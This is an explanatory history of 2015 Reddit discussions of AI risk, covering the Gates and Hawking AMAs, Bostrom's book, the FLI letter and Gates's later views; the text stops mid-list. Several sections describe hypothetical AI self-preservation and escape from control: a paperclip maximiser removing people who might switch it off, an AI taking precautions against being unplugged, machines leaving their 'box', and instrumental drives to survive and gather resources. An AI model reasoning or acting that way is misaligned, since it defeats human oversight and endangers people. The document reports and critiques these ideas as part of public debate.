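# AI Risk on Reddit in 2015: the Gates and Hawking AMAs, r/ControlProblem and the Founding of OpenAI

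## How Reddit worked, and who had discussed AI risk there by the end of 2014

Reddit is an American website, opened in 2005, where people post links, news and questions, comment on one another's posts, and vote posts and comments up or down. During 2015 it became one of the places where many people encountered the idea that machines more intelligent than people might endanger humanity. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, answered a question about this danger there in January, and the physicist Stephen Hawking answered several in October. In August a user opened a forum on the site dedicated to the problem. In December a group that included Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, announced OpenAI, a research laboratory founded partly because of the same worry.

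People were already arguing about AI risk before 2015, including on Reddit. Information about those earlier Reddit discussions comes mainly from reports of the threads in news stories, newsletters from the organisations involved, and blogs whose writers copied out exchanges they liked. These reports are fairly good evidence of what a famous person answered, but poor evidence of what the audience cared about, because a blogger may pick two questions out of a thread of two thousand comments.

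### Subreddits, votes and the AMA

Every post on Reddit belongs to a subreddit, a forum devoted to one subject, with a name that begins with r/, such as r/science or r/Futurology. Any established user can create one. The creator becomes its first moderator, an unpaid volunteer who sets and enforces the subreddit's rules and can appoint other moderators. Readers subscribe to subreddits, and Reddit fills each reader's front page with ranked posts from them.

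Reddit ranks posts and comments mostly by votes. An upvote moves an item higher on the page, where more people read it, and a downvote moves it lower. *Consumers and Curators* (2017), a study of browsing and voting on the site, found that users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. Interaction fell sharply again after the 25th post, where Reddit's page ended by default.

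Readers can sort the comments under a post by number of upvotes ("top") or by the ratio of upvotes to downvotes ("best", the default). Either way, Reddit ranks a comment only against other replies to the same post or comment, so a dull reply to a popular comment can appear above a good comment made directly on the post. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) notes that a single downvote may be enough to drop a comment out of sight when it is already low in a big thread.

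An AMA, short for "Ask Me Anything", uses this system for a public interview. Someone opens a thread with a title that introduces the host. Readers post questions as comments and vote on each other's questions. The host then replies beneath the questions he or she picks, sometimes in a fixed slot. *Addressing immediate public coronavirus (COVID-19) concerns through social media* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2020) analysed a session in which two emergency physicians in Boston took questions about coronavirus from 2 to 4 p.m. on 11 March 2020.

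The moderators of r/science ran a stricter version, the Science AMA. The chemist Nathan Allen started the series in January 2014, according to *An emerging form of public engagement with science* (Hara, Abbazio and Perkins, 2019). Moderators checked that each host was a scientist and scheduled no more than one session a day to avoid overlap. They also checked the credentials of readers who asked, and gave them a tag showing their field and level of education. They later changed the procedure for Hawking. The series ended in May 2018, after Reddit altered its voting algorithm and participation collapsed.

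Voting can favor an early question over a better one posted later. Suppose a thread opens at noon, the host starts answering at 5 p.m., and 200 readers arrive every hour. Question A goes up at noon, and one in ten people who see it upvote it. Question B, posted at 4:30, is better and gets an upvote from one in four people who see it. But only 100 readers arrive between 4:30 and 5, and only a fifth of them scroll far enough down the page to see B. By 5 p.m., A could have about 100 upvotes, while B would have about five.

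| Question | Posted | Readers who see it | Share who upvote | Votes at 5 p.m. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | noon | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| B | 4:30 p.m. | 20 | 1 in 4 | 5 |

Question B would have had 250 votes with the same exposure as A. A host who starts at the top will answer A and may never reach B.

A similar pattern appears on Reddit itself. Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024), in *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, collected more than three million comments from eleven mental-health subreddits and used a language model to score each one for quality from 1 to 10. Reddit's top-ranked comment scored 5.63 on average, while the highest-scoring comment under the same post averaged 7.83. Early comments also received a larger share of the votes, partly because they were visible for longer. To account for this, the researchers simulated voters who arrived at an even rate and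 voted at random among the comments already there. Real early comments still did better than the simulated ones. The likely reason is that voters look mostly at comments already near the top. Reddit adds to this advantage by placing the earlier comment first when two have equal votes.

People asking for help with depression differ from people questioning a celebrity, and a language model's scores are a debatable measure of quality. But the finding about timing does not depend on those scores. If an AMA question was heavily upvoted, many readers liked it, and it was probably posted early.

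### Superintelligence and the control problem

Much of the vocabulary of the 2015 discussions about AI risk came from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom asked what would happen if people built a machine much more intelligent than themselves, and whether they could ensure beforehand that they would survive it. The book came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September (Chen, 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*).

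A superintelligence, in this usage, is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, so a program that excels only at chess does not qualify. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects, such as a disaster that people survive but can never recover from. The control problem is how to ensure that a machine more intelligent than its makers does what they want. r/ControlProblem, the subreddit created in August 2015, is named after it.

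The problem would be easier if the makers could correct their mistakes as they went along. They might not get the chance if there were an intelligence explosion, in which machines able to improve their own design rapidly became more intelligent. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965. In a line quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, he wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it.

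Bostrom's best-known example of a bad goal is the paperclip maximiser. In an interview with his publisher, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asked readers to imagine a superintelligent agent whose goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. The goal involves no malice, but there would be fewer paperclips if people switched the agent off, so it has a reason to get rid of people first. It could also make paperclips from the atoms in human bodies. Writers on the subject call staying in operation and gaining resources instrumental goals, meaning goals that an agent seeks because they help it achieve almost any other goal. Bostrom therefore claimed that most final goals would lead to the destruction of humanity if an agent were capable enough to achieve them fully.

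Nobody would choose that goal, so the example is easy to laugh at. In a short history of the idea, Muehlhauser (2012) pointed to a story that is harder to dismiss, Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette *With Folded Hands*. In it, people build machines "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", and the machines interfere with every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. Most people would approve of the instruction on first reading, but it leaves out nearly everything they value apart from safety.

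Asked whether people could just pull the plug, Bostrom answered that a superintelligent agent would expect them to try and would take precautions. He added that chimpanzees and gorillas would gain little even if every human had an off-switch on the back of the neck.

All this assumes that the machine is an agent, pursuing a goal across many situations, and that it is able enough to defeat human resistance. If either assumption is false, the paperclip maximiser is just a faulty factory. A commenter who was developing AI software attacked the first assumption in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a November 2014 thread on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worried about AI. He wrote that AI did not have to mean a fully autonomous agent, and that he could program an agent that never wanted to leave its box. Another commenter agreed that people could build such systems, but replied that they would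 be strongly tempted to let clever machines design cleverer ones. After twenty rounds of redesign, it would be hard to be sure that the last machine still wanted to stay in its box, and only one team would have to try this. The second argument seems better, since people could build a safe design without everyone using it. But it does not establish that the twentieth machine would be dangerous, and in 2014 there was no such machine to examine.

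### Muehlhauser and Bostrom answer questions

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote that short history, ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In August 2012, two years before Bostrom's book, he held an AMA on r/Futurology and offered to answer anything about AI progress, forecasting and "Friendly AI", the institute's term for AI that reliably does good. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reports that the thread drew 2,150 comments and 1,329 upvotes, and also mentions coverage in the magazine *WIRED*.

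Two of the exchanges survive in *Luke Muehlhauser*, a page on the culture blog Afflictor. In one, a reader asked whether computers that outdid people at everything would take over all the interesting work, leave people with manual labour, and cause an "existential crisis". Muehlhauser agreed about the interesting work but said robots would be better at manual labour too. The major worry, he replied, was a crisis that was existential because it killed everyone. If researchers managed to get superhuman AI working in humanity's favour, and people "merely" had to deal with a philosophical crisis, he wrote, "I'll be quite relieved".

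The other questioner asked how long today's young people would live. Muehlhauser declined to guess, but suggested that superhuman AI could speed up science so much that people might live for millions of years, provided somebody first did the research to keep the AI from accidentally causing a catastrophe. His institute was asking people to fund that research.

Two more such sessions followed in 2014, within five weeks of each other. On 20 August the physicist Max Tegmark took questions on r/IAmA, a general subreddit for AMAs. Tegmark had co-founded the non-profit Future of Life Institute (FLI) that year. FLI's notice of the event, *Max Tegmark* (2014), lists existential risks and AI safety among the subjects, along with physics and his book on the mathematical universe.

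Bostrom answered questions in the Science AMA series on 24 September, in a thread with his new book in the title. One of his answers has since been quoted elsewhere. Humans, wrote Bostrom (2014), in *Science AMA series*, are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and fill that niche because they got there first. The remark supports his argument about machine intelligence. If evolution stopped as soon as it had produced a mind just good enough to build a civilisation, there is no reason to think humans are near the upper limit, and a machine might far exceed human intelligence.

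A reader in Australia asked whether machines would permanently put people out of work. Bostrom replied that they eventually would, once it became cheaper to do almost everything by machine. People would then have to live on income from capital and on transfers, in a culture that no longer looked down on idleness. The exchange survives in *I Think Eventually We Will Have Technological Unemployment*, a post on Afflictor, the blog that also preserved the Muehlhauser answers. One blogger chose both exchanges, and the choice may reflect only that blogger's interests, so it doesn't show that Reddit's users cared more about jobs than about extinction.

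### Musk's deleted comment

The last episode of 2014 was accidental and involved Elon Musk. In October, at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk had called AI probably "our biggest existential threat" and compared work on it to summoning a demon. The next month "The Myth of AI", with a lead essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, appeared on Edge.org, a site run by the literary agent John Brockman where scientists and writers respond to one another's essays. One of the responses was a comment under Musk's name. It said that AI progress was "incredibly fast", and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast. DeepMind was a London AI company that Musk had invested in and Google had bought that January. The comment put "the risk of something seriously dangerous happening" in "the five year timeframe", or ten years at most.

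The comment soon disappeared, but by then the r/Futurology user Buck-Nasty had a screenshot. The screenshot spread through Reddit and from there to the press. Both SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* credited it.

Some readers of the LessWrong thread doubted the screenshot of the vanished comment and suspected a hoax. One guessed that a crank had written to Edge in Musk's name, and another pointed out that anyone could easily fake the image. Musk's spokespeople confirmed to reporters that the text was authentic, but said he had meant it as an email to Brockman and not for publication.

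Bustle reported that the comment came from Musk's verified account, which is odd for a private email. SlashGear and IBTimes UK printed the same forecast, but SlashGear's version referred to "artificial general intelligence", meaning a system with broad, humanlike abilities, and IBTimes UK's only to "artificial intelligence".

Musk's forecast was bold for its day. When asked two months earlier how long it would be until machines became superintelligent, Bostrom had replied that nobody knew; the median estimate among the AI experts he had surveyed was a 50% chance of human-level AI by the middle of the century. Musk's claim was hard to check because he did not define "something seriously dangerous". People in the LessWrong thread proposed meanings ranging from a machine takeover to bots that eliminated a tenth of all jobs. Years later a commenter there declared the prediction wrong, "happily!",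 and another replied that the ten-year part was still open. The ten years ran out in November 2024, and no superintelligence had escaped onto the internet, which was the danger Musk had described. In April of that year, Fortune (2024) had reported his new guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025.

Some news coverage in 2014 presented AI risk as a threat from robots. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* carried a headline about killer robots arriving within five years, and Bustle also wrote of killer robots. Musk's comment was about "digital superintelligences" and whether companies could keep the bad ones off the internet, and it did not mention robots. Bostrom had tried to prevent this confusion in September. When his interviewer asked whether people should stop building robots, he replied that his concern had "nothing in particular to do with robotics".

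## January 2015: the FLI open letter and Bill Gates's answer

Some AI researchers disliked the talk of killer robots as much as Bostrom did, and in January 2015 they tried to calm it with an open letter. On 2 January, FLI had brought about 70 researchers together in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for three days of talks about AI safety. It invited no reporters, so that people could speak freely, and declined to give out a full guest list. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) tells this story while angrily attacking the press coverage that followed.

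### What the letter asked for

FLI released the letter on 11 January. The journal AI Magazine later printed the full text as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). According to the letter, AI had become good enough at tasks such as speech recognition that even small improvements were worth a lot of money, which drew more investment and led to further improvements. The signatories thought the benefits could be huge, and mentioned the end of disease and poverty. But most research so far had produced techniques "neutral with respect to purpose", meaning methods that make a system better at whatever its owner wants done. They recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and explained that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

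That is close to the control problem, except that it applies to any AI system, including a self-driving car. The letter does not mention superintelligence or extinction, and its only warning is about "potential pitfalls". An attached document listed research topics in law, economics, computer security and other fields, with one section on superintelligence.

The open letter had over 70 signatories on the day of its release, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. It had nearly 7,000 by the time AI Magazine went to press. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed first, and Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, signed third. The three founders of DeepMind also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who were among the best-known neural network researchers. Other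 signatories included Bostrom, Musk, Hawking and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. The magazine's list of early signatories does not include Gates.

Signers of the letter disagreed about whether machines would ever escape human control. They could all sign because the letter did not commit them to an answer, so a signature is poor evidence that the signer feared superintelligence.

### The headlines and the readers

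Many headlines gave the opposite impression. In *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future*, Littman quoted one about an "Ominous Warning" from top scientists and another about AI experts pledging to "Protect Humanity from Machines".

Popular Science blamed the coverage on haste, saying reporters had read the letter online and reused old quotations from Musk and Hawking without calling anyone who had worked on it. The magazine called two people who had. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned about systems that reach a goal in unanticipated ways, such as a mortgage lender's software that breaks privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about superintelligence.

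Musk then announced that he was giving $10 million for research to keep AI beneficial, which FLI would distribute as grants, and he spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The Popular Science writer added a note admitting that he had underplayed FLI's interest in acting on superintelligence. The headlines were therefore less wrong about FLI than about the letter. FLI does not seem to have resented the coverage. Its own announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), lists BBC and CNET, the two outlets that Popular Science had singled out, as sample coverage.

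Nobody seems to have documented how Reddit's users received the letter. The closest record is a thread on Slashdot, an older technology site with a different audience and voting system, so it serves only as a comparison. On 15 January, malachiorion (2015) presented the Popular Science article there as his own work in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, a post that drew 227 comments.

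Many commenters wrote about their distrust of journalists, and few discussed the letter's recommendations. Those who argued about AI mostly argued about timing. A programmer put dangerous AI about a century away and compared worrying about it to worrying about the Sun burning out. Someone answered that a threat 500 years off is not like one five billion years off, and that by the programmer's logic people should stop talking about global warming. Another commenter argued that the human brain proves such intelligence is possible, and that once AI can help improve itself, people may go from "not even remotely close" to too late faster than they expect. A sceptic recalled hearing the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predict in 1975 that nearly the same thing would happen in the 1980s.

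### Gates answers beastcoin

Gates held his AMA on the afternoon of Wednesday 28 January. 5G Technology World, which gives the date as the 29th, counted 14,569 comments. Gates mainly wanted to discuss his foundation's work, including a machine that turns sewage into drinking water. The Fiscal Times reported that readers asked about Bitcoin and whether he had a pet, and joked about old Microsoft products. AI also came up repeatedly.

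A user called beastcoin asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. The user also asked whether end-to-end encryption of everything on the internet could protect people from it, reasoning that "the more the machines can't know, the better". End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* printed the question and the reply in full and noted that Gates ignored the part about encryption.

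Secrecy might slow down a machine working against people, since it would benefit from reading their plans. But encryption protects a message only while it is being sent. A machine better at programming than any human might break into the phone where the message is readable, or trick the recipient into passing it on. Encryption also wouldn't change the machine's goals, which were the source of the danger in Bostrom's argument.

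Gates replied to the rest of the question, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He said machines would first do a lot of people's jobs without being superintelligent, and that this "should be positive if we manage it well". "A few decades after that", they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He agreed with "Elon Musk and some others" and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

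Beastcoin had asked how large the threat was. Gates did not say, nor did he explain why greater intelligence would make a machine dangerous. He had been more precise a week earlier in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, in a passage reproduced in the LessWrong thread *Bill Gates*. He distinguished two threats in that interview. One was that AI would replace workers too quickly, which he did not expect to be dramatic within ten years but thought could be within 20 to 30. The other was "strong AI" that controls resources and has goals that conflict with those of humans. He called both "very worthy of study and time".

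Together, the two answers suggest that Gates expected superintelligence to become a concern roughly between 2055 and 2075, if job losses became serious between 2035 and 2045 and "a few decades" means two or three. He may have been counting from when machines started taking jobs, which would make the dates earlier. Gates agreed with Musk that there was a danger, but apparently expected it later than Musk, whose deleted comment two months earlier had put serious danger five to ten years away.

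Gates told Levy that he was "certainly not" among those who would stop or delay AI because of these threats, but that he was closer to "the Elon Musk, Bill Joy camp" than to Google's. A LessWrong commenter found this odd, since Joy, a computer scientist, had called in a 2000 essay for a halt to research in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology.

Gates's other answers in the AMA were consistent with his expectation that AI would be useful for decades before it became a concern. He told one reader that programming was still a safe career, and described a Microsoft project called Personal Agent, which would remember things for its users and help them decide what to pay attention to.

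### Horvitz and Littman disagree

Horvitz was more optimistic that same week, in a video marking a prize for his AI research. He said of the worry that people would lose control of some AI systems, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen," because people would be "very proactive" about how they used such systems. Over a quarter of his laboratory's attention and resources went to AI, according to the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*.

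Gates and Horvitz were closer in their views than The Week's *Bill Gates* suggested when it presented them as opponents. Both expected great benefits from AI and neither wanted to stop its development, and Horvitz had signed a letter calling for the kind of research that Gates thought worthwhile. But Horvitz predicted that people would be careful and gave no evidence that their care would be enough. In the same video he called AI the "next if not last enduring competitive battlefield" among big technology companies. Competing companies have a reason to skip precautions, which weakens his forecast about control.

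Horvitz came closer than Gates to beastcoin's concern about the information available to machines. He worried that AI could invade privacy by combining scattered data about a person. He suggested designing services that collect only the information they most need, so that a user might have a one in 10,000 chance of anyone ever looking at a given query.

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, made a more technical case in the essay that quoted the headlines. He first published it on the science site Live Science on the day of Gates's AMA (Littman, 2015). He accepted that computers were improving quickly, and enjoyed Bostrom's speculation about what a superintelligence might do. But he said the intelligence explosion that would lead from one to the other contradicts what is known about computing.

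Part of his argument was that somebody has to build faster computers, that the cost of making chips rises steeply as they improve, and that quantum physics limits how fast a transistor can switch. This is a good reason to doubt that a program could become vastly more capable overnight just by thinking about its own design, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could do so over several years with factories and money. The argument also leaves out improvements in software, which can get more from the same chips.

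The other part concerned problems that computer scientists call NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case. Littman wrote that most computational problems associated with human intelligence are of this kind. If each item added to a problem doubles the number of steps needed to solve it, ten more items multiply the work by 1,024. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore handle only about ten more items in the same time. Selman similarly told Popular Science that adding resources does not bring an explosive rise in ability.

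Littman's example, factoring large numbers, is a poor one because most computer scientists believe factoring is hard but not NP-complete. He raised a larger difficulty himself when he wrote that people act intelligently despite these limits because "we cheat", using simplified models of the world and accepting some mistakes. A machine could cheat too, and do it better. His argument rules out a perfect mind, but the control problem requires only a mind much better than a human one.

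Littman later took a softer line than in 2015, when he used the phrase "purely science fiction". In Kaufman's *Conversation with Michael Littman*, he says people will probably build machines as intelligent as humans at some point, but that this is very far off and work on the long-term risk isn't valuable now.

Other researchers worried about the effect of the warnings. Bengio, who had signed the letter, told Popular Science (*Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, 2015) that people who believed the claims of extreme danger might attack AI researchers. In April, a researcher writing in TechCrunch (*Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, 2015) accused Gates, Musk and Hawking of "poisoning the well" about something they did not truly understand.

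Many people on LessWrong shared Gates's concern, but some doubted that he would put money into the problem. One commenter was reassured that a man with such resources had noticed it. Another replied that if AI was eleventh on Gates's list of threats, he might be too busy with the first ten. Someone else suggested that he would see no urgency in a danger more than ten years away, to which the reply was that he already funded clean-energy research, which also takes decades to produce results. It is unclear whether Gates ever funded research on the control problem.

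### Words that Gates did not write

Most outlets copied Gates's short reply accurately, but Latin Post's *Microsoft Founder Bill Gates Calls Artificial Intelligence One of Our Biggest Threats* ended its quotation with two sentences that Musk had spoken, almost word for word, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014. In them, Musk urged great care with AI and guessed that it was the biggest existential threat. The Week attributed them to Musk.

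| Statement | In Gates's reply | In Latin Post's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He is concerned about superintelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Machines will do many jobs first | Yes | Yes |
| This should be positive if people manage it well | Yes | No |
| The concern comes a few decades later | Yes | Yes |
| He agrees with Musk and others | Yes | No |
| People should be very careful about AI | No, Musk said it | Yes |
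| AI is probably the biggest existential threat | No, Musk said it | Yes |

The mistake was probably careless, since many articles printed the two men's remarks close together, but it changed what Gates meant. He had not ranked AI against other threats, and the headline depends on the other man's sentences. A reader who saw only Latin Post would also have missed the hopeful part of Gates's answer.

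### Gates from 2016 to 2026

The subject came up again in 2016, at Gates's fourth AMA, when a Reddit user asked whether he agreed with Musk and Hawking that AI was an existential threat and needed regulation. According to Hutt's *Bill Gates on Reddit*, Gates had not seen "any concrete proposal" for regulating it but thought the idea worth discussing. This time he warned that a few people might control a system of "extreme intelligence". That danger differs from the danger of a machine with its own goals, because it could arise even if the machine obeyed its owners perfectly.

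In 2023, after chatbots had made AI a daily topic, Gates sounded calmer than he had in 2015. In a March essay he credited Bostrom's book among those that had shaped his thinking, but he did not think the latest advances made the control problem more urgent, according to *[Linkpost] GatesNotes*, a forum post that summarises the essay. In April he rejected a proposal for a pause in developing advanced AI, which FLI had made in another open letter and Musk supported, according to Pringle (2023) in *‘It won’t solve the challenges’*. He told Fortune (2023) in May that a pause would stop the "good guys" and guarantee that somebody else built the strongest AI. By July he was describing the risks as real but manageable, in a passage that Slashdot's *Bill Gates Calls AI's Risks 'Real But Manageable'* quotes.

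Gates was still hopeful in January 2026, when he predicted "a new era of unprecedented progress" within a decade. GeekWire reported that his greatest worry about AI was that a non-government group would use open-source tools to design a biological weapon.

His tone changed that August. In his essay *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates wrote that AI would be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". He warned that more powerful models could begin to act against human interests and that "we could lose control", a line that Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development* took from CNN's report. In an interview with Fried (2026), published as *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, he said the chance of "a net negative outcome" on the current course was very high. In a New York Times interview that The Philadelphia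 Inquirer (2026) republished, he said he would raise AI alongside global health in every conversation with world leaders.

He also wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, though he did not expect one, because countries and companies had too much to gain from moving fast. This reverses what he told Levy in 2015. It is more consistent with what he said in 2023, since a slowdown that applied to everyone would not give the lead to the "bad guys".

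On 4 December 2026 Gates published an open letter to the incoming US Congress. He wrote that he had always wanted technology to advance as fast as possible, but "With AI, my feelings are different." *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026) lists his seven requests in order. He asked lawmakers to use AI in their own work, pay for trials of it in public services, create one office to direct federal AI policy, and prepare for job losses, partly by changing taxes to favour hiring people. He also asked them to require AI companies to share safety evaluations before releasing their most advanced models, and to report incidents. Finally, he asked for standards for AI companions that children use, and for stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.

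The request about advanced models is the kind of concrete proposal Gates had found missing in 2016. He also wants Congress to ban the release of sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove the safeguards, according to *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026).

In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, Gates expects AI to be "substantially better than people at most tasks" soon. In 2015 he had expected the danger from superintelligence to come a few decades after the loss of jobs. By August 2026 he was warning about both at once, and he told Axios that the risk of losing control of AI was already "flashing either yellow or red".

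## July to October 2015: Stephen Hawking's Science AMA

Hawking took questions in a Science AMA that opened on 27 July 2015, and the moderators posted his answers on 8 October. Gates had told Reddit that he was concerned about superintelligence without saying why, but Hawking gave reasons. He described how a machine without ill will could ruin humanity, and why it might try to stay in operation and gather resources even if nobody had designed it to.

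### The moderators' revolt

Earlier that July, much of Reddit had shut down. On 2 July the company dismissed Victoria Taylor, who coordinated AMAs and often mediated and transcribed them, according to MPR News' *Ellen Pao out as Reddit CEO* (2015). The moderators of r/IAmA, who had no warning, made their subreddit private, which closed it to everyone else. Moderators of other large subreddits did the same.

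*Moderator Solidarity on Reddit* (Matias, 2015) counted 2,278 subreddits in the protest, including six of the ten largest. Most of the blackout ended within hours, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *With Reddit blackout, users revolt for second time this summer*. The article quoted a moderator who wrote that Taylor's departure had set off the protest, but that many moderators already felt the company did not respect their unpaid work.

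Ellen Pao, the interim chief executive, apologised on 6 July and resigned on 10 July (KQED, *Ellen Pao Resigns as Interim CEO of Reddit*). She wrote that the board had asked for faster user growth than she thought she could deliver. Sam Altman was on the board, according to Ingram (2015) in *Can Reddit save itself by going back to the future?*. Altman helped to found OpenAI five months later.

Hawking's session opened 17 days after Pao resigned. Taylor's absence probably mattered less on r/science than on r/IAmA, because r/science's volunteers ran their own AMA series.

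### Nine thousand comments and about ten answers

Most AMA hosts type their replies live, but Hawking was almost completely paralysed by a motor neurone disease and wrote by picking words from a scrolling screen. The moderators therefore split the session into two parts, in an announcement quoted in *Here's your chance to ask super-genius Stephen Hawking (almost) anything* (Darrow, 2015). Readers would post questions and vote for their favourites. Hawking would then choose the ones he felt able to answer, and the moderators would later paste his replies into the thread.

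Questions closed on the morning of 4 August. The Christian Science Monitor's *Got a question for Stephen Hawking?* reported that many participants doubted that AI was a threat, and that some of the most popular early questions came from professors and graduate students. Other participants asked how to regulate AI. One early question was whether the world needed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee the ethical use of AI.

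Hawking answered one person who had begun by admitting to being "rather late to the question-asking party". Late questions tend to go unseen in a live AMA, but the longer window for questions and Hawking's freedom to ignore the ranking may have helped this one.

Hawking selected about 15 words a minute and composed the replies over several weeks in his free time, according to UPI (2015). His AI answers total a little over 500 words, so typing them at that speed would have taken well under an hour. Quartz's *Stephen Hawking* also attributed the delay to his busy schedule.

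The thread drew over 9,000 comments and was the third-largest AMA in Reddit's history, according to WIRED's press release on PR Newswire, *Stephen Hawking Answers Questions About The Future Of Technology* (2015). CNN's story, published by KSL as *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA*, reported 9,000 questions, but that is probably too high because some comments would have been replies or jokes. CNN counted 11 answers and Quartz counted nine, so Hawking answered roughly one in every 800 to 1,000 comments. In six ordinary Science AMAs from 2017, Hara and colleagues found that hosts answered between 18% and 74% of the questions.

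WIRED and the telecoms company Nokia sponsored the session as part of #maketechhuman, a campaign about how people want technology to shape their lives. Their press release stated that Gates had signed the January open letter, and CNN repeated this, although Gates is not on the list of early signatories that AI Magazine printed.

### Competence, timing and self-improvement

Hawking answered six questions about AI, which Tegmark (2015) reproduced in full in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. One came from a teacher whose classes always ended up having "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher told students that the media exaggerated the danger, and that the real risk was the one in any complicated program, which may behave unpredictably in unusual cases because it has no motives and only optimises a function that people wrote. The teacher asked whether Hawking's view could be reconciled with this.

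Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented people. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if its goals did not match theirs. He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who does not hate ants but drowns them because their anthill is in the area to be flooded.

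The teacher and Hawking differed mostly about scale. When an ordinary program optimises the wrong thing, somebody usually notices and fixes it, whereas the ants can do nothing about the dam. The ant example is a good answer to anyone who thinks a dangerous machine must be evil, but it gives no reason to expect an AI to care as little about people as the engineer does about ants.

A recent graduate in AI and cognitive science asked whether Hawking was warning about current techniques or about the distant future. Hawking replied that he meant the distant future. He said researchers did not agree on how long human-level AI would take, so readers should not trust anyone who claimed to know for sure whether it would arrive in their lifetime. He added that working out how to make AI beneficial might take decades, and he wanted to start at once "rather than the night before the first strong AI is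 switched on".

This argument works even for someone who expects AI to arrive late. Suppose the safety research takes 30 years and the machine could arrive at any time between 20 and 100 years from now. Starting today might still be too late, and waiting 20 years for clearer signs would make that far more likely. The argument depends on early research being useful, and in 2015 it was hard to know which kind of machine to study. Hawking also wrote that human-level AI would probably be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, but he gave no reason for ruling out something in between.

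Another reader asked whether a creature could be more intelligent than its creator, and how far people could raise an AI's intelligence without being overtaken. Hawking replied that humans had evolved from less intelligent apes and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. He put the threshold at the point where an AI becomes better than humans at designing AI and can improve itself without their help. He wrote that an intelligence explosion might follow, ending with machines that surpass humans in intelligence by more than humans surpass snails.

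These examples answer the reader's first question by showing that greater intelligence can come from less. But neither apes nor Einstein's parents designed their descendants, so the examples don't show whether an intelligence explosion would follow. That depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. If every redesign makes a machine 10% more capable, 50 redesigns make it about 117 times as capable. If the first redesign adds 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the machine never becomes more than about 21% more capable. Hawking did not say which pattern he expected, or how long a redesign would take. Littman had objected in January largely because he thought that improvements in computing got steadily harder to make.

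### Who owns the machines

A user who arrived late to the AMA asked whether machines would put large numbers of people out of work. Hawking replied that if machines produce everything people need, the outcome will depend on how it is distributed. Everyone could live in "luxurious leisure" if people shared the wealth, or most could end up "miserably poor" if the owners of the machines successfully lobbied against redistribution. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome.

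The investor Marc Andreessen mocked this on Twitter as the old fallacy that machines reduce jobs, and suggested that someone buy Hawking an economics textbook. CNN's report, quoted in a blog post titled *Stephen Hawking*, sided with Hawking and cited the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who considered technology the main driver of the recent rise in inequality.

Andreessen was answering a slightly different point from the one Hawking made. Hawking had accepted the questioner's premise of widespread automation and discussed how to divide what the machines produced, a question that solving the control problem would not settle.

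### The biologist's objection

A biologist objected that Hawking's fear seemed to assume AI would behave like a new species competing for the same resources. The biologist argued that living things compete because billions of years of selection have favoured those that reproduce most. Nobody has to build an AI that way, and there was no reason to think it would be interested in reproducing at all, so the biologist asked why it would be a threat.

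Hawking agreed that people should not expect an AI to have the goals of an evolved creature. He then gave the same reply that he gave to another reader, who had asked whether an AI would have a drive to survive. Set out in steps, with one assumption that he left unstated, it goes like this:

1. A designed AI can in principle have any goal.
2. Whatever its goal, it is more likely to achieve it if it survives and has more resources.
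3. An extremely intelligent AI will recognise this and act on it (the unstated assumption).
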